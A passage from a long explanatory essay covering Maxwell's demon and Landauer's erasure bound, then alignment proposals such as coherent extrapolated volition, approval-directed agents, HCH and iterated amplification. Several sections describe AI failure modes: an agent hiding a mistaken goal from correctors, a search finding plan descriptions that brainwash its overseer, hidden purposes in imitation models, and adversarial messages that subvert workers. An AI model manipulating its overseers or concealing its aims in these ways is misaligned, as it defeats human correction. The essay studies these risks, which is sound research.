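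Maxwell wanted to show that the second law is statistical and holds for people because they handle molecules in bulk. He wasn't proposing an engine, and he added that we can't do what the demon does, "not being clever enough". The demon became a threat to the law later, when physicists asked whether a device could do its job. Norton, in *The Worst Thought Experiment*, credits Marian Smoluchowski with the first good answer, in 1912. Smoluchowski considered replacing the demon with a tiny trapdoor on a spring, which molecules could push open from one side only. But a trapdoor light enough for a single molecule to open is also light enough for its own heat to make it flap about, so it lets molecules through in both directions.

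That left open whether an intelligent being could do better. In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a box, kept at temperature *T* by its surroundings. The demon repeats this cycle:

1. It slides a partition into the middle of the box, trapping the molecule on one side.
2. It finds out which side the molecule is on.
3. It attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule, by bumping against it, pushes it to the far end and lifts the weight.
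4. It removes the partition and starts again.

In step 3 the gas expands from *V*/2 to *V*. A gas of one molecule at volume *v* has pressure *kT*/*v*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so the work it does is the integral of *kT*/*v* from *V*/2 to *V*, which is *kT* ln 2. The energy comes from the heat of the surroundings, so the demon has turned heat entirely into work, and it can repeat this any number of times.

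Szilard proposed that step 2, finding out where the molecule is, must create at least as much entropy as the rest of the cycle removes. Physicists accepted this for decades. Léon Brillouin supported it by imagining a demon that has to shine a torch on the molecule, using light energetic enough to stand out against the glow of the warm surroundings.

Charles Bennett argued that a demon could in principle measure the molecule's position without dissipating energy, but must record the result, "left" or "right", and clear this record before the next cycle. Clearing it turns either of two possible states into the same blank state. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, so the difference has to go into the surroundings, usually as heat. Rolf Landauer had calculated in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹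 joules at room temperature. This minimum exactly cancels the work gained from the molecule. If the demon keeps its records instead, it uses up one blank bit of memory in every cycle, so it doesn't return to its starting state.

On this account, the demon thought experiment fails because it doesn't count the demon's memory. Its conclusion is about total energy and entropy, so the total has to include everything the demon uses. Turing's thought experiment also leaves out the resources needed to supply the clerk's paper, but its conclusion isn't about those resources.

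### Who disputes the demon's bill

Physicists and philosophers still disagree about this explanation. *Exorcist XIV* (Earman and Norton, 1998) began a long attack on it. Bennett thinks their best objection is a dilemma. If the demon is an ordinary physical system that obeys the second law, we already know it fails without mentioning information. If it doesn't obey the law, no principle linking information to entropy can stop it. Bennett concedes that this objection has some merit, but thinks people who hear about the demon reasonably want to know exactly where it goes wrong. Jeffrey Bub's *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation* also defends the erasure account against Earman and Norton.

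Norton's other main objection is that the usual account still leaves out most of the bill. The partition is as warm as everything else, so it jiggles, and making it lighter only makes it jiggle faster. According to Norton, a step at this scale can be made more likely to stay finished than to undo itself only by creating entropy:

Δ*S* = *k* ln(*P*<sub>fin</sub>/*P*<sub>init</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>fin</sub> is the probability that the system is in the intended final state, and *P*<sub>init</sub> the probability that it has slipped back to where it started. Odds of only 20 to 1 require creating about 3*k* of entropy, more than four times the 0.69*k* that Landauer and Bennett attribute to erasing a bit, and the demon has to create entropy this way at every step of the cycle. Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, accepts that erasure must create a minimum amount of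 entropy if it leaves no trace of the old record anywhere, but he still finds that the main source of entropy at this scale is suppressing the jiggling.

Bennett replies to such objections with designs for idealised machines whose energy use per step falls towards zero as they run more slowly. He acknowledges that most discussions of such machines ignore hardware errors, so the two disagree partly about which idealisations are fair. Speed matters here in a way it didn't for Turing's clerk, because a slow machine may be able to do the same computation with less energy.

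Others reject both accounts. Kastner argues that measurement does defeat the demon, because of the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics. She also reports that Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker think a demon is compatible with the laws of physics. Experiments haven't ended the dispute. In 2012 Bérut and colleagues announced in *Nature* that they had confirmed Landauer's principle, but Norton denies that they did.

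All of them except Hemmo and Shenker think the demon fails because the story gives it something for free that it couldn't actually get for free. Norton blames the storytelling for how long people took to notice this. Readers let a thought experiment leave out distracting details, which is usually fair. When Einstein imagined a chest pulled through empty space, he didn't have to say what was pulling it, because the answer made no difference to what a person inside would observe. Szilard's readers also let him assume a weightless partition that slides without friction, but in his case the omitted details did make a difference.

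### What survives slowing down and splitting up

The same omission can invalidate one conclusion without affecting another, so it helps to ask which property a thought experiment is about. The table lists what can happen to some important properties when people slow a process down or divide it among many workers.

| Property | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The function computed | Yes, if the inputs stay the same and the workers correct their mistakes |
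| The validity of a proof | Yes, if someone correctly checks each step against the lines it depends on |
| Real-time control | Not if the world changes before the next step is ready |
| A worker's grasp of the whole | Often not, because each worker may see only a fragment |
| Cost | Often not, because more workers shorten the wait but have to be paid and have to send one another their results |
| Resistance to hostile inputs | Not reliably, because an attacker can divide something harmful into pieces that each look harmless |

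## One person thinking for thousands of years as a standard of judgement

Several proposals in AI alignment define the right decision as the one that a person, or humanity as a whole, would reach after far more thought than anyone has time for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*. The designers of an AI system describe a way of finding out what is good instead of listing it themselves, and the system acts on its prediction of the result.

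*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in alignment, motivates the approach with a thought experiment in which the ancient Greeks had to program a superintelligence. They might have told it to bring about glorious deaths in battle. A list of values written today could look as bad to our descendants. But the Greeks knew that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so they could have asked for what they would want if they knew more and had heard more arguments.

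### The main versions

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*, as opposed to his decision. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should follow humankind's volition, meaning what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we hope to be, and had matured together for longer. It should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, nearly everyone would presumably want to avoid being turned into paperclips, but people could still differ over pizza toppings. According to Arbital, this is far too difficult a target for anyone's first advanced AI.

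Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, wanted a standard that someone could write down exactly. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) proposes, roughly, taking an accurate computer model of a person, placing it in a simulated setting with vast computing power, and adopting whatever values the simulated person eventually settles on. People facing a possible catastrophe could then leave the philosophical questions to the simulated person, who would have more time. Christiano didn't think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences.

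In 2014 Christiano suggested judging single actions instead of the whole future. An AI called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such a system an *approval-directed agent*. A few hours of imagined thought may be enough, because Hugh only has to judge what to do next, and he can approve of a wiser overseer later. But Arthur can't use abilities that Hugh wouldn't appreciate. In chess, for example, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones.

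In return, mistakes should do less damage. If the designers accidentally describe an apathetic Hugh, Arthur becomes a lazy assistant, and someone will probably notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it.

Hugh still has to choose his ratings with care. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, Arthur takes the detour, because crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99.

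### Why the slowness does no harm

ARC, the Alignment Research Center, explains part of its research with a question from number theory: what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors? Answering it directly means factorising more than a billion numbers, which would take a clerk about 120,000 years at an hour each. Yet a mathematician can say at once that the answer is close to a half. The clerk's slowness doesn't make the question vague or the estimate wrong. Similarly, an AI system could act on a good guess about what Hugh would say after 10,000 years without simulating any of that time.

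But the mathematician's question has exactly one answer, which is correct by definition, and proofs and smaller cases support the estimate. With an imagined thinker, though, different ways of imagining the thinking might lead to different answers, the answer might be a bad one, and a fast system might have no reliable way to predict it.

### Whether there is one answer

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how unreliable an extrapolation is. *Spread* is high if the person might end up wanting many different things, depending on chance or on calculations that nobody can carry out. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should wait for a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

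The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that there may be no single answer even in principle. He had been inclined to think that what is valuable, relative to you, is whatever an idealised version of you would value, but he found it hard to say which version that is. If a robot's goal of making paperclips were written in a separate part of its program, we could make the robot cleverer and check that the goal hadn't changed. People's values are tangled and aren't stored separately like this. The idealisation is also supposed to determine what those values are, so we can't use them to check whether it has gone wrong.

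One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Whether she "really" values only her own interests then depends on whether her idealised self has read it. After reading it, she would say that it had opened her eyes, but a victim of brainwashing might say that too. The order in which someone reads books and has experiences might also matter, even if they eventually get through all of them.

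Letting the person choose the procedure doesn't help much. People's present preferences about how to reflect are often confused, and some people would choose never to hear an opposing argument. Asking what procedure their idealised selves would choose is circular. The idealised self's endorsement of the procedure that produced it isn't enough either, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would endorse the brainwashing.

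Carlsmith also considered asking what ten copies of him would conclude after a thousand years, with further copies checking every step. He saw no reason to choose those numbers over a hundred copies or a billion years. Taking the limit still leaves a choice of how to take it, just as Norton's infinite rotor has no definite lift until we say how it became infinite. We could increase one person's time without end, or increase the number of people, or have each generation design the next, and these processes might approach different conclusions.

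Combining many people's wishes adds another choice. In one proposal, everyone's extrapolated selves bargain with one another, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Arbital records an objection by Thomas Cederborg, which Yudkowsky accepted in 2023. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future is good. To the other 99%, the lottery is then worth

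0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is worse than no future at all. The 1% could therefore demand control of nearly everything in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky added that anyone who might miss this problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to put his proposal into practice.

Carlsmith's arguments are a bigger problem for a theory of value than for a safety standard. He accepted that his possible idealised selves might agree about a lot. Hardly any of them would want to fill the universe with helium or spend their lives eating bricks, so those would be mistakes for him even if the selves disagree about everything subtle. Yudkowsky's earlier proposal has a similar asymmetry. If our very distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand, that is a reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes but not to make everyone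 eat them. An AI that used the standard mainly as a veto could avoid the worst outcomes without knowing which future is best.

### Whether the answer would be good

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern Branwen examines a chamber from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* in which two people can live through a year while one day passes outside. If people used it continuously for about 27 years of outside time, 10,000 years would pass inside. Gwern could think of surprisingly few uses for it.

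People in the chamber age at the usual rate, and they can't leave early, fetch anything or send a message. They can't run a clinical trial. They would even have trouble combining other people's published results, because papers often leave out necessary figures and someone has to ask the authors for them. A researcher with no one to argue with can waste a year on a mistake that an outsider would have noticed. A group does better but tends to make shared errors. Gwern expects that academics who shut themselves away for a thousand years would almost certainly waste the time. Pure mathematicians might benefit, though seldom enough to justify the cost.

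Gwern thinks a person emulated on a computer would avoid most of these limits. An emulation needn't age. It could use the internet, ask people outside to do experiments, work on something else while it waited, and slow itself down if it had nothing to do. People who doubt that fast minds would have much advantage may be picturing someone locked in the chamber.

The locked chamber is, however, a fair picture of Christiano's 2012 standard. Critics worried that an AI might influence the hypothetical person to choose values that were easy to satisfy. The obvious precaution is to let nothing in from outside. The person could then spend 10,000 years considering whether punishment is ever just, but couldn't find out whether an untested drug is safe. With enough computing power, they could work out what every theory about the drug predicts, but not which theory is true. Designers can partly fix this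 by having real scientists do the experiments and asking what the person would conclude if told the results.

Nobody knows whether the person would stay sane. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, and nobody has lived 80 times as long. Christiano also worried that someone who spent that long in a thought experiment might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they were living in a simulation, which would be true in the 2012 version. He thought these dangers would be much less severe if the question were what he would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions.

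Giving the person company might help. Yudkowsky insisted that an extrapolation shouldn't show the person you would become "alone in a padded cell", partly because living among other people helps to make us nice. But a simulated society could also develop cruel fashions or pressure its members into agreement. Restarting the person every morning with only yesterday's notes, like Turing's forgetful clerk, might also help. The person wouldn't have time to go mad, although a bad idea could still pass from one note to the next.

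One critic concluded more generally from such dangers that "right" can't simply mean "whatever the process produces". We can already describe ways the process could go wrong, such as everyone in it being bullied into the same opinion, and we would call the result mistaken. So we must have some other idea of what we are looking for. This is a good argument against using the process to define value, though the process might still be the best guide available.

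The main reason to trust this standard at all is that people already prefer considered judgements to hasty ones. They put off difficult decisions when they are tired, cold and angry. Philosophers fly to conferences because they expect to think better with more time and more critics. People also ask themselves how they would feel if they understood a situation properly, and those who wait and learn more are often glad they did.

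But all this experience comes from delays of hours, months or at most decades. How far it supports the 10,000-year version depends on how the risk of going wrong grows with time. There are about 26 doublings between one hour and 10,000 years. If each doubling has a 1% chance of ruining the person's judgement, they have a 77% chance of getting through them all. If each year has a 0.1% chance of ruining it instead, their chance is about 1 in 22,000. Nobody has evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth, so it is safer to take short steps and have real people approve each one before the next. Even then, deciding what counts as an improvement at each step is partly a choice about values.

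### Many short thoughts in place of one long one

Researchers discussed the long-thinking person in an online exchange about training models that know more than their supervisors. One example was a business owner who can't tell whether an AI has drafted a good contract. After studying the relevant law for a year, the owner might judge it as well as an expert, but no one can wait a year for each contract. The hope was that HCH, the tree of copies who answer one another's questions, could provide the benefit of that study without the wait.

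Another participant saw no reason to expect this, since nobody in HCH thinks for long. A defender gave the example of choosing where to live among 300 cities, each with 30 neighbourhoods, with 30 things to find out about each neighbourhood. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 22 years of full-time work. Many copies of that person could check one thing each and pass their findings up to a copy who makes the final choice. The sceptic said this assumes the problem divides into parts, and the defender agreed. House-hunting divides unusually well, so the example doesn't show much about harder questions.

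Several defenders then made a more modest claim. One described the comparison with a person thinking for a long time as mostly an intuition pump for the idea that a large team of non-experts could be as capable as an expert. The team might be that capable even if it thinks nothing like one person with more time.

One participant in the exchange also noted that people tend to presume that a human who thinks for a long time will be aligned. The participant said this presumption needs to be justified for HCH, and also for a real human who somehow lived for 10,000 years. A year of legal study would make the business owner a better judge of contracts, but it wouldn't guarantee that the owner still cared about treating customers fairly. If we don't know that the long-thinking person keeps good values, then proving that HCH reaches the same conclusions would show that it is capable, but not that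 it is safe.

### How a fast system could predict the answer

Developers can ask people for their judgement after an hour, a week or a year of thought, train a model to predict it, and test the predictions on new cases. They can't collect judgements that took 10,000 years, so they would have to rely on the model's predictions holding for periods far longer than any they had tested.

Some of those predictions are easy. Christiano pointed out that even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. Guessing that he would object to being killed doesn't require simulating millennia of thought. But predicting what he would conclude about a deep question in ethics might be nearly as hard as answering it.

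A harder problem is that Arthur looks for the action Hugh rates highest, and Hugh's ratings may contain errors. Suppose a simulated Hugh reads a description of each plan and turns a dial to show his approval. If Arthur searches through enough plans, he may find one whose description effectively brainwashes Hugh. That plan would get the top rating even if carrying it out had no such effect in the real world. Giving Hugh more time might make this worse, since he would also be exposed to a manipulative description for longer. Christiano replied that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions, and that Arthur should search over single actions rather than whole sequences. He admitted that a wide enough search would still turn up actions that Hugh misjudges.

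Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes a way to get a smarter Hugh. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can then oversee one slightly smarter again, and so on up to the limits of the available technology. At each stage, the overseer's extra thinking time only has to make up for a small difference in ability, and nobody has to predict the result of 10,000 years of thought all at once. But the method works only if each new agent can't hide what it knows from its overseer and each overseer can recognise a real improvement. An error in the first few stages could be passed on to all the later ones.

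### The standard in current research

Researchers at ARC hope to estimate how often a neural network would do something catastrophic by studying its weights and how they formed during training, without waiting for a catastrophe in a test. They would then train the network to lower that estimate. In a 2026 account of this work, a researcher speaking only for himself lists "something to align to" among the missing ingredients. He wants a mathematically well-defined function that scores the goodness of a model's outputs, or perhaps of states of the world. The function may be slow and impractical, which makes sense if ARC can estimate the scores without computing them, as with the prime factors.

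He does not want to use an imaginary committee of the thousand greatest minds. He finds it more plausible for an AI to keep its user safe and help them learn about the real world, guided by their present preferences, and to leave hard questions to the user's future self. This avoids many of the problems with 10,000 years in isolation, because the future user will have lived among other people and seen how things turned out.

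The AI can influence the user, though, unlike an imaginary overseer. If the AI's score depends on what the user eventually thinks, it could raise the score by improving the world or by changing the user's mind. The researcher considers telling these apart a real technical problem that ARC's methods would have to deal with. He says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align an AI to, and he expects that it will be years before anyone there can test an answer.

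## HCH: a tree of short-lived copies, and whether good workers make a good whole

HCH replaces one person who thinks for thousands of years with many copies of that person who each think briefly. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) introduces it with a man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems.

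One reader couldn't see how the process would ever produce an answer. If Hugh responds to a question by putting the same question to the machine, so does every copy, and nobody does any work. Another reader replied that whether the process produces an answer depends on Hugh's strategy. Suppose someone asks him to prove a mathematical conjecture. He can't, but he sees that he could if he had three smaller results, so he asks the machine to prove each one. The copy who receives the first result splits it again, and one of that copy's helpers gets a piece small enough to prove directly. The proofs then travel back up, and Hugh puts them together.

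We can avoid the circularity by defining HCH one level at a time. Let H(*Q*, *M*) be the answer Hugh gives to question *Q* in a fixed time if he may put questions to *M*. Then:

- HCH₀(*Q*) = H(*Q*, nothing), which is Hugh's answer when he works alone.
- HCHₙ(*Q*) = H(*Q*, HCHₙ₋₁), which is his answer when he may question copies one level down.

The full HCH tree has no last level. Hugh's fixed time covers only his own thinking, not the time he spends waiting for his helpers. In the basic version, the copies communicate only through questions and answers. In a stronger version, they can also talk to one another directly and use a shared memory.

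### A tree with ten levels

Suppose Hugh may ask ten questions, each copy may do the same, and there are ten levels of copies below him. Everyone has 15 minutes. The number of people in the tree is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10¹⁰ ≈ 11 billion,

which is more than are alive today. Together they do about 2.8 billion hours of work, or 317,000 years without a break. At $20 an hour, one answer would cost about $56 billion. Nine-tenths of the people are on the bottom level, where they have no helpers.

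The elapsed time depends on whether people need one answer before they can ask the next question:

| How each person asks their ten questions | Elapsed time |
|---|---|
| All at once | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Five at once, then five more that depend on the first answers | 3 weeks |
| One at a time, each depending on the last | 317,000 years |

The tree takes only 11 sessions of 15 minutes, one for each level including Hugh's, if everyone asks all their questions at once. But when each question has to wait for the answer to the previous one, no two people work simultaneously, and the extra workers save no time. The figure of "under three hours" therefore holds only for problems that people can divide before they know any of the answers.

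It is hard to guess what such a tree could do. A commenter called cousin_it asked Christiano to name the hardest problem he could imagine it solving if each person had a day and could ask ten questions, and the tree had ten levels. That makes about 1.1 billion people and three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that the tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if the people could use some of the extra means of communication. He added that it was hard to know and that most people weren't so optimistic. Cousin_it replied that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical worker would do all day.

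### Iterated amplification

Nobody would ever run this tree. Christiano's plan for approximating it, *iterated amplification*, has these steps:

1. Train a model to answer simple questions as the person would.
2. Give the person a harder question and let them put smaller questions to the model.
3. Train the model to give, on its own, the answer that the person reached with its help.
4. Go back to step 2 with the improved model.

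If the model learned perfectly, it would match Hugh alone after step 1 and gain one level of the tree each time it went through steps 2 and 3. Each round needs only a person and a few runs of the model for every training question, because the model immediately answers what would otherwise take a whole branch of the tree. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that if each worker asks two questions, 100 rounds approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰. The amount of training grows with the number of rounds, while the imaginary tree doubles in size each round.

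A real model may not be as capable as the tree, however. Christiano noted that such a system can't be more capable than the learning method behind it, and he didn't know whether it would match that method. He also saw a conflict between usefulness and safety, because a person who refuses to rely on anything doubtful will produce a less capable system, but one more likely to reflect that person's interests.

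*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders 2018) explains that the method aims only to produce an aligned system about as capable as some known unaligned one. Christiano did not claim that such a system could solve every problem a human can, or that it would never do anything catastrophic.

The trained network also doesn't have to resemble a tree inside, so a good answer from the tree wouldn't guarantee a good one from the network.

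### The case for HCH

The hope behind HCH and iterated amplification rests on an argument like this:

1. Hugh wants to help, and he answers easy questions sensibly in the time he has.
2. He can split harder questions into easier ones until every piece is easy, and he can combine the answers.
3. Neither the splitting nor the combining sets anything harmful in motion.
4. A deep enough tree would therefore answer hard questions helpfully.
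5. A model can learn to give the answers that the tree would give.
6. So people can train a model to answer hard questions helpfully.

The first premise is much easier to accept than its equivalent for one person who thinks for 10,000 years, because we have plenty of experience with decent people working for a day. Nobody has to judge a finished plan that is beyond their understanding, either, since each person judges only a small piece of the work.

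Splitting questions up is plausible for some tasks, such as proving the conjecture or comparing neighbourhoods before buying a house. To argue that it works much more generally, one explanation of Christiano's ideas used Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years. Suppose also that people with an IQ 20 points lower need 100 years to make the progress that the cleverer person makes in one. Three such steps lead down to an IQ of 120, so someone of that ability could prove the theorem in

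2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

According to the explanation, we may doubt this only because we have no feeling for what two billion years of reflection could achieve. That is a fair warning about intuition, but the figure of 100 is a guess. If an idea is beyond a person, no amount of time will help them grasp it. Christiano accepts that chimpanzees have such a limit, but he thinks most humans are above the threshold at which further thought can eventually reach anything.

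Even if he is right, two billion years of one life differ from two billion years divided into days. In a tree with ten questions per person, twelve levels below the top would provide enough workers, but each would start the day knowing nothing of what the others had done. One critic pictured a scientist who needs a week to absorb everything discovered so far and then vanishes, leaving a successor to do the same the next week. Christiano answered that no single worker has to absorb it all. The workers could divide the knowledge as well as the work, though he called it an open question whether that is possible.

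### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky set out his objections to this plan in 2018. He began by saying that a system whose parts are all aligned isn't necessarily aligned, and he expected Christiano to agree. Assuming that HCH must be good because the people in it are good is Searle's mistake in reverse.

In an earlier conversation, Christiano described how a large version might work. People would live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other workers, and nobody would understand the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

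Yudkowsky's main argument was that a person's good values affect only what that person understands. The man in Searle's Chinese room, for example, can't use the Chinese symbols to order a meal he likes, because he doesn't understand them. Yudkowsky likewise saw no obvious way for workers' values to affect what a huge bureaucracy does with an understanding that none of the workers has.

He tested the idea on a specific invention, Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. To choose weights that reduce a network's error, it helps to know how steeply the error changes in each direction, and also how that steepness itself changes. The second kind of information fills a table called the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods avoid writing out this table. They compare the slope at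 the present weights **w** with the slope a tiny distance ε away in some direction **v**:

H**v** ≈ (∇*f*(**w** + ε**v**) − ∇*f*(**w**)) / ε

Here *f* is the error, ∇*f* is its slope, and H**v** is the Hessian multiplied by **v**. The method can compute its next change to the weights from that product alone.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation as his example because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design. People can think of an ordinary second derivative as acceleration, but he could think of nothing comparable for Hessian-free optimisation. He asked Christiano to imagine workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic, are clever enough to understand algebra by evening, and then stop existing, and asked how any number of them could invent the method.

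The only way he could see was for the workers to carry out the steps of some vast program that does the inventing, as an immortal dog might if trained to operate a Turing machine, the formal version of Turing's clerk. But then the program's aims would matter, not the workers'. Letting good people write a different symbol whenever their conscience told them to wouldn't help. They wouldn't understand the method or the thoughts that involved it, so they wouldn't know whether the program was using the method for good or evil.

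Yudkowsky also considered a tree that searches for whatever wins its workers' approval. If the search were much cleverer than people who live for one day, he expected it to find ways to manipulate them. Christiano had suggested that the first workers might be less capable than an average human, and Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a system of one-day workers with IQs of 90 would ever invent fire or the wheel.

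### Whether a model could imitate the workers

Yudkowsky was more enthusiastic about imitation because it could avoid a common problem with training. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it was designed to do nothing else, such as secretly making the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have no hidden purposes that the person lacked.

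But he thought that exact imitation would be harder than outperforming people. A human is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A machine that could imitate a person exactly would therefore need all of that person's abilities and more, so developers would have to build something very powerful before they could use it to make anything safe. An imitation good enough to fool human judges would be easier to build, but it could contain any harmful feature the judges can't detect.

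He also doubted that repeated amplification would keep improving the system. Christiano had compared it to AlphaGo, a program that searches possible moves in the game of Go, learns to predict the results of its search, and then searches again from a better starting point. But AlphaGo's training relies on the rules of Go, which determine who won. If someone instead trained a Go-playing network to reach in one step whatever conclusion it would reach by running for longer, there would be no outside measure of whether its play was improving. HCH has no outside measure either, so it can only be as good as the answers its workers would eventually reach.

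### Christiano's replies

Christiano thought that a system becomes misaligned only if some process inside it pushes towards a harmful result, as when a search for approval finds a way to manipulate people. He therefore wanted to start with weak models that contain no such process, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing one, and repeat. He said he wasn't claiming that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned".

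He agreed that good workers could carry out a harmful search without realising it, and that the plan would then have gained nothing. He therefore thought the dispute was over whether people can divide difficult thinking into parts without relying on that kind of search. He hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and running the experiment. Hessian-free optimisation itself couldn't be the test, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

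In another discussion, Christiano answered a similar example about calculus. He argued that many workers can divide up anything that people can write down formally, because formal rules let them slowly reach what an expert sees by intuition. The workers could then use mathematics that none of them fully grasps, which brings back Yudkowsky's question of how they could tell that a theory they apply mechanically isn't a program with aims of its own. Christiano answered that such a program would have to think about how to subvert the system, and that the workers can catch it as long as they can also divide up the job of understanding those thoughts.

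He accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a serious problem, because he expected people to converge on good enough answers even if each had only a short time.

He also agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted a more capable overseer, made of many copies of the model, to inspect its inner workings for hidden purposes. He also wanted ways to find situations where the model would behave especially badly. An imperfect imitation would make plenty of mistakes, but he wanted them to make it less useful rather than dangerous. He said he would largely give up hope if someone convinced him that either kind of check was impossible.

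Christiano's answer requires every *combination* of parts to be harmless, as well as each part, so it doesn't assume that harmless parts make a harmless whole. This requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. *Universality and Security Amplification* gives an example in which a worker asks one helper "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. The worker then asks another helper which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question is harmless by itself, but together they produce a system that pursues a possibly mistaken picture of what the user wants, which is the outcome Christiano hoped to avoid.

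He concluded that the workers must be sensible and also understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. He expected this to go well only because he expected theorists to make progress on the question. His view implies that good intentions are not enough to make the tree safe. This is a substantial concession to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't show that workers with better theories would fail too.

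### How much each worker should see

Even a worker with good values and a good theory can read a message that changes their mind for the worse. Christiano called such a message an *attack* and distinguished it from a random lapse. He imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If several copies of him did the same job and compared results, they could usually outvote one that lapsed. But an argument clever enough to make one copy sabotage the project would probably work on the others too.

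Saunders identified two pictures of the worker in Christiano's writing. In *high-bandwidth oversight*, the worker has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much as that time allows. This is how most people imagine HCH. In *low-bandwidth oversight*, the worker sees only very short messages and can pass longer ones on to others without reading them.

Christiano felt fairly safe with only 10⁸ possible messages and quite unsafe with 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, two words give 10⁸ messages, and seven or eight give about 10³⁰. He based the lower figure on how many messages people could test. One person working full time and trying a new message every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten people get through two million. He thought that if they looked for dangerous messages instead of picking at random, they would find them at least ten to a thousand times as often.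 Their search would then be about as good as checking 100 million messages at random.

He had a further argument for why splitting up a question should make it safer. He measured the complexity of a question *Q* as

*k*(*Q*) = −log μ(*Q*),

where μ(*Q*) is the probability that he would come up with *Q* if he made up questions at random. One way to make up a question is to start from a larger one and pick one of its parts. "When did this happen?" could be part of asking whether some event caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Because many larger questions lead to it, it is more probable than any of them, and so less complex. If each question has 16 parts, each part must leave out about five bits of information about the original. An attack that needs a certain complexity to work should therefore fall apart as the workers split it up. Christiano was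 sure that this wasn't quite the right definition, but he thought something like it could work.

The same splitting removes information that the workers need. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who discussed the proposal with Christiano at length, gave the example of an expert translator. She learned to translate French into English through long experience, but she can't explain most of what she knows and can use it only when she reads a whole sentence. Her skill is useless if each worker sees just a word or two. Wei Dai could see no way for her to match a good translation program except by acting as a "human transistor", carrying out the program's arithmetic and ignoring what the words mean.

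Christiano had accepted that the tree would translate badly. He expected repeated amplification to produce workers who knew no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He hoped enough of them together could still reason about anything, and would learn to use outside experts and data safely. He thought they could recognise a cat in a photograph, for example, by reducing "it has pointy ears" to claims about lines and angles, and finally to claims about single pixels. But a commenter on Saunders's post replied that people can reliably tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how they differ.

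Saunders also argued that if there are only 10⁸ messages, someone could record the worker's response to each and replace the worker with a lookup table. This table would be small, unlike the one in Gyges's Chinese Room. At 30 seconds an entry, about 500 people could fill it in during one working year. So anyone who doubts that copies of such a table could do a task together should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could do it.

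Protecting the workers from manipulation therefore makes them more like the man in Searle's room. The people who write the table can still put good judgement into it, but they have to work out their methods in advance, since no worker will see enough of a problem to notice that a method has gone wrong. Saunders thought that low-bandwidth oversight would require people to first find an explicit way of reasoning about everything that matters, including difficult questions in philosophy, rather than having an AI learn to reason from them.

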